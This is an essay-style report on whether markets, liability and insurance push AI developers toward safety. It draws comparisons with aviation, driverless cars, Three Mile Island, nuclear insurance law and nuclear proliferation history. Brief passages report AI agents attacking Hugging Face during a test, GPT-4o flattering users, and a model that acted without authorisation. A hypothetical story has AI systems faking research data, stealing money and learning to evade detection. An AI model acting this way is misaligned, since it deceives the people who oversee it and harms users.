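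If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each task, and failures were independent, the risk of at least one failure would be about 1% over ten million tasks and about 63% over a billion. A company that tested the system on ten million tasks would probably see nothing wrong. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since millions of customers may be running the same model with the same flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about software in general, citing the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many machines ran it.

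They nevertheless expect people to hand over important work slowly. They note that organisations that predict criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because it's hard to know how a complex model will behave outside its tests. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because safety concerns limited how fast companies could expand their trials on real roads. If people always waited like this, unreliable systems would do limited damage, because nobody would give them anything important to do.

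This is the best reason to think total harm will stay manageable while control is still imperfect. But it describes how cautious institutions adopt AI, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage before release, during a test. It also depends on companies being willing to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to make most of them wait, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business.

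## When customers and investors pay for safety

Premise A3 of the optimistic argument is that poorly controlled AI is bad business. Narayanan and Kapoor share this view, and LeCun put it more bluntly in an interview with The Hub (2023). He argued that only people with bad intentions would have a reason to build dangerous machines, because "if they're dangerous, people will not want them."

The pressure reaches a developer in several ways. Customers leave an unreliable product for a better one, and people it has hurt can sue. The developer also can't sell it for valuable work, because a customer gains from handing over a task only if:

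money saved per task > chance of failure × cost of a failure to the customer

Suppose an insurance company saves $10 each time AI handles a claim, and a mistake costs the company $1,000. The AI is worth using if it fails on fewer than 1 claim in 100. If a mistake costs $100,000, the AI has to fail on fewer than 1 claim in 10,000. A developer that wants to sell AI for work where mistakes cost more therefore has to make it more reliable, even if no regulator requires it.

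But the customer counts only its own costs. If the AI fails on 1 claim in 200, the insurance company gains an average of $5 per claim. It would still gain money if every failure also cost a stranger $100,000.

### Where the market supplies safety

Nielsen regards market-supplied safety as a basic part of progress and the reason toasters don't electrocute people. His AI example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught in 2016 to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He argues that this public failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such output.

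Aviation is Nielsen's best case. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years, halving about every nine years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what he would change if he had a free hand. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strongly the market already demands safety, but it also shows customers turning down safety they find unpleasant.

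Nielsen argues that aviation has a good safety record because a crash harms consumers immediately and they can see what caused it. Markets are much worse at preventing harm that takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or that falls on people other than the buyer and seller, as with polluted rivers. He expects much of the harm from superintelligence to be of this kind. It could stay hidden in the models for a long time, and it could come from the combined progress of many companies, so nobody could blame any one of them.

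Aviation also owes its safety partly to governments, which certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes. American aviation companies lobbied for the first federal safety law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because the public was afraid to fly. Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation, along with steamboats, mines and meatpacking, among the industries where companies neglected safety until regulation held them responsible for the results. When LeCun compared AI to airliners in his TIME interview, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to today's safety record.

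Driverless cars are better recent evidence for A3. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which has expanded cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success, though they say it is too early to judge Tesla, which has also been aggressive.

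The victims in Arizona and San Francisco were not customers, so these cases show that a company can lose money by endangering outsiders. But it was obvious whose car was responsible, and California could revoke a permit. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, and companies have had little commercial reason to make them safer. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

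### What Three Mile Island cost its owner

LeCun also gives a nuclear example. He told The Hub that people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s but dropped them because they were too dangerous. Customers had little to do with those decisions. Ford's nuclear car, the Nucleon, never got beyond a scale model. Project Orion, the spacecraft he mentioned, would have flown by setting off nuclear bombs behind it. The US government stopped funding it after signing a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in space.

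Power reactors are a better test, because companies built them and lost money when they failed. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 had been in commercial service for three months. Its owner, General Public Utilities, had spent about $700 million on it. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, and the company's insurance on the plant covered $300 million of that. Pennsylvania's utility regulator stopped the company from charging customers for the damaged reactor, and the NRC kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985. The company suspended its dividend and came close to bankruptcy.

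People outside the plant received far less. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the lost reactor and the clean-up together cost more than 20 times as much. Because the containment had held, most of the financial damage fell on the owner, although other utilities, taxpayers and electricity customers helped pay for the clean-up. Operators of similar reactors could see that preventing a meltdown was worth a great deal of money.

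This pressure came from shareholders, lenders and regulators. Customers could not switch to a safer supplier, because American utilities were local monopolies in 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year and ordered expensive changes at every plant. Rival utilities agreed to inspect and grade one another through an industry body, INPO, because one company's accident could ruin all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for the same reason.

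Even so, INPO needed a regulator to back it up. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president left within months.

AI developers have some stake in each other's safety, since a disaster at one would probably bring new rules for all. But a nuclear utility in Ohio lost nothing by explaining a faulty valve to one in Pennsylvania, because they didn't compete for customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do compete, so sharing details of how a model fails is riskier for them, especially since those details can reveal how the developer trained it.

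### Why Congress capped liability

Investors refused to accept liability for the worst reactor accidents long before Three Mile Island. In the mid-1950s, American insurers formed pools to cover reactors but offered at most $60 million of coverage for each. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that they would not go ahead without protection from claims on that scale.

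Congress gave companies this protection later that year in the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for one accident to $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest. The limit was 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case. Private companies would risk the cost of a plant, but they built reactors only after the government removed the risk of a much larger loss.

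Congress later replaced the government's share with the industry's own money. Owners now carry $500 million of liability insurance for each large reactor. If an accident costs more than that, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million per large reactor, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. An owner in Arizona therefore has a financial interest in how safely a company in Georgia runs its plant.

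Japan, by contrast, put no limit on an operator's liability. In practice, though, shareholders could lose only what their company was worth. Before the Fukushima accident, the Tokyo Electric Power Company had a market value of about ¥3.5 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion, six times as much. The state had already taken control of the company in 2012 to keep it from collapsing, and public money has financed much of the compensation. Despite their company's unlimited liability, the managers had not acted on their engineers' tsunami calculation.

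### A precaution that no company would buy

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion could cause a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion, and could cut the chance of that catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% by spending $10 billion.

| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $5 trillion | $50 billion |
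| Expected loss at 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss at 0.5% | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Gain from the precaution | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Gain minus the $10 billion cost | $15 billion | −$9.75 billion |

Society would gain from the precaution and the developer would lose, so a developer that cares only about money declines it. The developer still has some incentive to be careful, because it would pay for any equally effective precaution that cost less than $250 million. The precaution in the example would become worthwhile to a developer with $2 trillion at stake:

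$10 billion ÷ 0.005 = $2 trillion

The people who run AI companies care about things other than money, including their own survival, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is much protection. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of their book's online supplement, gives the example of Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, who poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. It adds that many AI executives openly acknowledge the danger and carry on anyway. Lawsuits offer no protection in the worst case either, since human extinction would leave nobody to bring one.

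After a smaller disaster, it can be hard to tell whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may be split between the company that made the model, the cloud provider that runs it, the business that turned it into an agent and the user who gave the agent its task. Open models make responsibility even harder to assign. A developer can also use its contracts to limit what customers may claim. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American courts rejected such disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still accept them for software. Someone who has no contract with the developer is in a better position, at least if they can show which company caused the harm.

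From December 2026, according to Axios, a new European Union directive will make it somewhat easier for people to claim compensation for damage caused by defective AI products. That strengthens the incentive to prevent ordinary failures, but it doesn't increase the amount of money a developer has.

### Nuclear insurance as a model for AI

Cristian Trout argues that nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposes that developers of the most advanced models should have three kinds of liability for accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one:

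- **Strict:** victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- **Exclusive:** the developer alone would be liable, which would settle the question of whom to sue.
- **Limited:** there would be a cap, as there is for reactors.

Developers would also have to buy insurance. Trout argues for this partly because a developer that underestimates a danger is more likely than the others to press ahead, and an insurer with its own money at stake would provide a second opinion. He expects insurers to do what they did for nuclear power, where they modelled accidents, inspected plants, advised on prevention and lobbied for stricter rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes how insurers could charge less to companies that meet safety standards, as car insurers do with careful drivers.

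Insurance would have to cover very large losses to change the developer's decision. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed special liability rules for AI that suddenly becomes very powerful. The blog post *foom liability* takes up his idea and suggests that the most ambitious developers should carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. In the example above, even $100 billion of cover, with premiums that accurately tracked the risk, would raise the developer's gain from the precaution from $0.25 billion to only $0.75 billion, so the developer would still turn down the $10 billion precaution.

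Trout says that insurance is no substitute for regulation. In a theoretical paper, Chen and colleagues similarly find that liability has limits. Making AI companies pay more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. But liability alone cannot produce the best outcome when the aim is to reduce the risk of extreme harm, and rules that limit the risk directly can work better. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian MPs that it makes sense to hold developers liable but that this won't remove the incentive to race towards superintelligence, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

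In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure developers against losses too large for any private insurer. It would charge each developer a fee based on estimates of the risk from experts, including the developers themselves. This comes closest to closing the gap, because the developer would pay for the danger in advance rather than after a disaster had bankrupted it. The fees would be only as accurate as the estimates, though, and Ng's and Yudkowsky's estimates would differ by a factor of many thousands.

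Private insurers have been cautious. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a single AI fault. Other insurers, including Munich Re, sell cover for an AI system's errors after examining the system.

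Insurers also excluded reactor accidents from ordinary home and business policies in the late 1950s and covered them through the specialist pools instead, so the AI exclusions may be an early stage of the same process. For now, the exclusions leave many companies without cover for AI risks, so those companies have no premium to reduce by being careful. The exclusions are also some evidence that insurers, whose business is pricing risk, don't think the market is already controlling AI risk.

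### Why careless companies survive

Yudkowsky and Soares reject some optimists' view that careless companies will fail on their own. In their supplement, the answer to *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* begins, "Not in general. Corner-cutting is often competitive." Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies paid enormous sums but are still among the largest companies in their industries.

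Nielsen, by contrast, thinks Boeing's losses of billions of dollars show aviation safety working well. Both readings are reasonable. The losses gave Boeing and its competitors a strong reason to prevent similar crashes, but the prospect of such losses did not prevent these ones, even in an industry where the harm is immediate and visible. Airlines also had few alternatives, since Airbus, the only comparable manufacturer, had a waiting list several years long.

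Volkswagen fits Nielsen's theory better. The extra exhaust fumes harmed people on the street, while owners got cars that performed well, so they had no reason to complain. It took researchers with portable test equipment, and then American regulators, to expose the fraud.

A market can recover from a corner-cutting company if the damage is limited, and aviation became safer after the 737 MAX crashes. The examples are weak evidence about whether an AI catastrophe is likely, but they are evidence against the idea that the developers most likely to cause one will go out of business before they can.

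### Faults that customers don't notice

Customers can pay for safety only when they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a future with this problem in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. At first, AI customer service systems invent facts about products, tell people how to do illegal things and sometimes insult them. Companies train the systems to stop, complaints decline, and commentators conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

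Later in the story, more capable systems fake data to make their research look successful, or steal money because someone told them to earn it. Companies again train them to stop. The number of known incidents falls, and an executive shows a colleague a chart on which more powerful systems cause fewer problems. The colleague replies that the systems may have become better at avoiding detection. One system had stolen money, and the company's researchers still couldn't explain why after studying it for a week.

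Karnofsky presents this as a story, not as evidence, and doesn't claim the details are likely, but the reasoning is sound. A developer that removes a fault and one that teaches its model to hide it will produce the same chart, and customers will pay them the same price. The second may even have an advantage, because hiding a fault could cost less than finding its cause.

Developers have a commercial reason to look for deeper problems. They use their own models for research and programming, and a system with a 1% chance of sabotaging its owner would be badly suited to this work. But this motivates them to fix only the problems they suspect. A more dependable product could also make matters worse, since a system with a hidden harmful goal would be more dangerous if it were competent and consistent.

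In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. After widespread complaints and mockery, OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days of releasing it. This small example supports A3, since customers objected and the company acted quickly.

OpenAI's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is less encouraging. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the existing protection against flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Customer approval therefore helped to create the fault. The company caught it because the flattery was absurd enough for people to post screenshots, and a subtler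 version might have passed as an improvement.

### Slowing down alone

In an online argument with Yudkowsky in 2023, LeCun wrote that at worst nobody would find a way to make advanced AI safe, and so nobody would deploy it. A commenter on *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* replied that the real disagreement was about how much warning there would be and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop.

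In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence for LeCun's view and for A3. Few businesses would want an agent that does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI gave up a launch rather than sell one.

It isn't clear how much credit customers deserve. OpenAI was also under political scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and it may have been more worried about regulators than about sales. Shelving a product doesn't delete the model, either. Customers can influence what a company sells, but they have little say in what it trains and tests internally, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

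A company that holds back also risks that a rival won't. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models' capabilities, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accused Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments when it couldn't meet them.

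A reasonable defence of the change is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and less careful ones continue. But this implies that a company in a close race will find it hard to pay for safety if its rivals don't, even if its leaders want to. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who debated against LeCun in Toronto, made the same argument about handing decisions to AI, telling The Hub that companies that refuse to do it will lose to those that don't.

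Coordination could make a delay profitable for developers that could not justify delaying alone. Suppose that delaying a model reduced risk as much as the precaution above, and so was worth $0.25 billion to each developer. A developer that delayed alone might lose $5 billion if customers left for a rival. If every developer delayed, customers would have no rival to switch to, and each developer might lose only $0.2 billion, slightly less than the delay was worth to it.

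This helps explain why developers have begun to ask for limits on themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, the one step a company can take without its rivals. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

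Mark Zuckerberg took a position closer to A3. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Such delays show that companies will give up some revenue for safety. Leading companies may also want everyone to slow down because it would help them keep their lead. But if customers and investors already paid enough for safety, Amodei would not have needed to ask his competitors to slow down with him.

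### When the customer wants a weapon

The nuclear record supports A3 only for reactors. The American bomb's only buyer was the government, and AT&T managed Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. No warhead maker lost business because its product might go off in a crash, and the government's own officers resisted some of the safety switches. Warheads became safer anyway, which is evidence that people can improve a technology without market pressure, but not that market pressure would have had the same effect.

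A military customer pays for reliability, but not for the safety of the people on the other side. Governments now buy AI too. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Within about a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

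## How nuclear knowledge became weapons

Argument B starts by assuming that once a destructive capability exists, somebody can make a weapon of it. Fission is the obvious example, since it was discovered less than seven years before the destruction of Hiroshima. But dozens of countries have since learned the same physics, and many of them have built reactors, without making a bomb. Any lesson drawn from nuclear history has to account for these countries too.

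### From moonshine to the first test

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get useful energy out of atoms was talking "moonshine". The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was so annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

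Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He spent years looking for an element that would release more neutrons than it absorbed, but in December 1938 he gave up and told the Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting.

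By spring 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb. They badly underestimated how much uranium-235 it would need, but their main conclusion was right, and they reached it only 15 months after the discovery of fission.

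Szilard tried to slow the spread of this knowledge by asking other physicists not to publish, but the Paris team published anyway. Hatz cites a study by the researcher Katja Grace, who found that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. American journals did stop printing research on fission in 1940, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence and wrote to Stalin in 1942 that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

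Some senior people still doubted that the bomb would work shortly before it was tested. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief military adviser, called the project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. The first test succeeded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Rutherford and Leahy both knew a great deal about the technology of their day, but neither foresaw how the new physics would change it. Their mistakes show that an expert's dismissal is not enough to rule a weapon out, though not that such dismissals are usually wrong, because few people remember the ones that turned out to be right.

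### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 63% of that went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium, and 21% went to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. So producing fissile material took roughly 84% of the money. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

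Fissile material was expensive because very little of it occurs naturally. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is chemically almost identical to the rest, so the plants had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so Hanford had to make it in reactors. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could build a bomb without turning the United States into a huge factory, and when he saw the project a few years later, he told a colleague that the Americans had done just that.

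By the end of July 1945, Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium for one bomb. The design was simple. A gun fired one piece of uranium into another, and the designers were so sure it would work that they didn't test it before Hiroshima. Plutonium needed a much harder design, so they tested that one in New Mexico.

Designing a crude bomb has become easier since then. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a method so simple he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published Taylor's remarks, at least two people came up with plausible home-made designs. Nobody is known to have built one, and Nielsen suggests this may be because they lacked fissile material.

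Soon after physicists understood fission, they knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. Building one required a government that could spend billions of dollars on factories. This difference between knowing how to make a weapon and being able to build it divides the first premise of Argument B into two parts.

### What reactors and bombs have in common

Civil nuclear programmes can shorten the route to a bomb, because two of their industrial processes also produce fissile material for weapons.

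Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3–5%, while a modern weapon uses about 90%. Most of the work of reaching 90% comes at the beginning. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 4%, an ideal plant would remove about 825 of the other atoms. Removing another 167 or so would bring the rest to 90%. A country that can make its own reactor fuel can therefore also make bomb material by running the uranium through similar equipment for longer.

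Every uranium-fuelled reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then be used to make new fuel or a bomb.

A reactor is much less useful to a bomb-maker without either process. The uranium in its fresh fuel is not enriched enough for a weapon, and the plutonium in its used fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste.

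### India's research reactor

India took the reprocessing route. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to slow its neutrons. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, rather than electricity, but they also produce plutonium.

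The National Security Archive notes that the agreement included only minimal safeguards, which gave India wide scope to extract plutonium from the used fuel. In 1968 Canadian officials were alarmed to find that India might be developing an explosive device. India insisted that it was free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions for work such as digging a canal. American officials replied that this amounted to developing a weapon, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city.

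On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", though the Carnegie Endowment says India has since admitted it was testing a weapon design. Foreign Policy (1986) described India as the first and only country to explode a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use.

The test broke no treaty that India had signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to build the bomb. *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2005) explains that the five are the countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India could have joined only as a country without nuclear weapons, so it stayed out.

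Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and other exporters became more careful. According to *The Nuclear Trade* (2018), by 1976 France and West Germany had joined the United States in promising not to export plants for producing plutonium. The main exporting countries also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asks buyers to accept international inspections.

### Two studies of civil programmes

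India's test shows that a peaceful programme can become a military one. Two political scientists have tried to measure how often this happens, and their answers seem at first to conflict.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share civil nuclear technology, materials or expertise. He found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the chance.

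His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), explains why. Civil nuclear assistance trains people, creates a bureaucracy with an interest in nuclear projects, and spreads equipment with more than one use. For example, the machines hospitals use to break up kidney stones need a very precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq bought several of these machines and asked for 120 extra switches as spare parts, but the extra switches never arrived.

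These results are hard to read as cause and effect, because the dissertation also found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology. Some governments may have signed agreements because they were already thinking about a bomb.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller looked only at power reactors. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme. The number of programmes in the table is calculated from his percentages.

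| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The first two rows suggest that power reactors make no difference to the risk or slightly lower it, while the last two suggest that they more than double it. But countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to afford. After Miller took wealth and industry into account, a country with a reactor running or under construction had odds of starting a weapons programme about 1.4 times those of other countries, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. A substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

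Once a country had started a weapons programme, having a nuclear power programme did little to help it get the bomb. Four of the nine countries that pursued the bomb alongside nuclear power got it, compared with three of the eight that pursued it without. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it in the first group would make the figures five of ten and two of seven. With so few cases, Miller's figures can't rule out a moderate effect, but they count against the old fear that power reactors lead most countries towards the bomb.

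Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also makes a secret programme politically harder, for two reasons.

The first is that other governments watch countries with nuclear power more closely. American intelligence underestimated the progress of weapons programmes in about 15% of its assessments when the country also had an energy programme, and in about 52% when it didn't. The difference came from more overestimates rather than greater accuracy: analysts overestimated progress in 48% of assessments of countries with energy programmes, compared with 15% for countries without them. Countries with energy programmes were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in any year they were pursuing a bomb.

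The second reason is that nuclear power makes a country dependent on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries were running power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to decide how to respond to American pressure over Taiwan's nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because it would soon get half its electricity from reactors and the United States controlled the fuel.

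Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power programme. By the early 1960s it had found that using its reactors this way would violate the spirit of its agreement with the United States, which had supplied their heavy water. The cheaper reactor design it then preferred needed enriched American uranium, which came with inspections. The power programme had thus become one of Sweden's reasons for giving up the bomb.

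Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. A country can learn a lot from foreign training and a small reactor without relying on anyone for its electricity. CIRUS fits this pattern because it gave India plutonium but no electricity that a supplier could threaten to cut off.

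The restraint Miller describes also works only if someone is willing to apply it. The United States never threatened sanctions against France, which used the same reactors to produce electricity and bomb material. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them when it had other priorities in the region.

### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. The actual number was six or seven in 1975, depending on whether one counts India after its first test, and is nine today.

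Kennedy was warning about what might happen if governments failed to act, but they did act. The United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate the NPT, inspectors began visiting civil plants around the world, and Washington pressured its allies. Miller suggests that fears about the spread of the bomb were partly a self-defeating prophecy. The low number of nuclear-armed states today is therefore poor evidence that Kennedy's worry was unfounded.

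Still, it tells strongly against one version of Argument B. Ten governments have built nuclear weapons, including one as poor as North Korea's, so the claim that somebody can turn fission into a weapon has held up well. The claim that everyone able to do it will do it has not. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have had enrichment or reprocessing facilities without ever acquiring a bomb. Together with the ten that did, this makes 31 countries with some ability to produce fissile material, of which about a third built weapons. (Some of the facilities were small, so the comparison is rough.)

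The scarcity of fissile material partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. It has kept countries without much industry or money from getting the bomb, and it slowed those that tried. But it can't explain why Japan, which has reprocessed its own fuel and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, has no nuclear weapons.

Inspections make it harder to divert material from a declared plant, but they may miss an undeclared one. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built an enrichment programme largely in secret, even though it was an NPT member. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. American analysts had missed the programme partly because they expected Iraq to need a large reactor.

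Alliances gave some capable countries less reason to want a bomb. Japan, West Germany and South Korea could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and they risked losing that protection if they built their own. South Korea started a programme in the 1970s but gave it up after the United States threatened its security guarantee, aid and nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. But Britain and France built the bomb even though they were American allies too.

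Many governments never tried to build nuclear weapons. Miller lists 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes that did not pursue a weapon between 1945 and 2009, and only four of them seriously considered it. Nuclear weapons are expensive, provoke neighbours and are of little use to a country whose rivals don't have them. It's hard to say how much of this restraint came from a lack of interest and how much from expecting to be caught. Miller thinks Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden might well have built the bomb if not for American intelligence and the threat of sanctions.

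The evidence therefore suggests that the difficulty of producing fissile material limited the possible builders to a few dozen governments, and that inspections, alliances, sanctions and a lack of interest then led most of those governments not to build nuclear weapons. Inspections, alliances and sanctions had a chance of working because there were so few governments to watch and bargain with.

### South Africa gives up the bomb

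South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It used its civil power programme to justify an enrichment plant and produced enough uranium for six bombs, with a seventh under construction. The bombs used the same simple gun-type design as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Sanctions did little to stop the weapons programme. Many were also aimed at apartheid, the government's system of racial rule, so South Africa's leaders doubted that giving up the bomb would get them lifted.

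The reasons for having the bomb then weakened. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office that year, also wanted to end the country's isolation. Some historians add that the white government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a successor led by the African National Congress. De Klerk ordered engineers to take the weapons apart. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme's existence in 1993. Inspectors then checked the records against the uranium.

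A country that reverses its decision to make a nuclear weapon still knows how to make one. South African engineers still knew how to build a bomb in 1993, and the country kept its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could check that nobody was turning the uranium back into weapons because there was a limited amount of metal to weigh and guard, but they had no comparable way to check what the engineers remembered.

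### If a bomb had needed only glass and metal

In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had not required fissile material that is hard to obtain. He imagines that in 1933 Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

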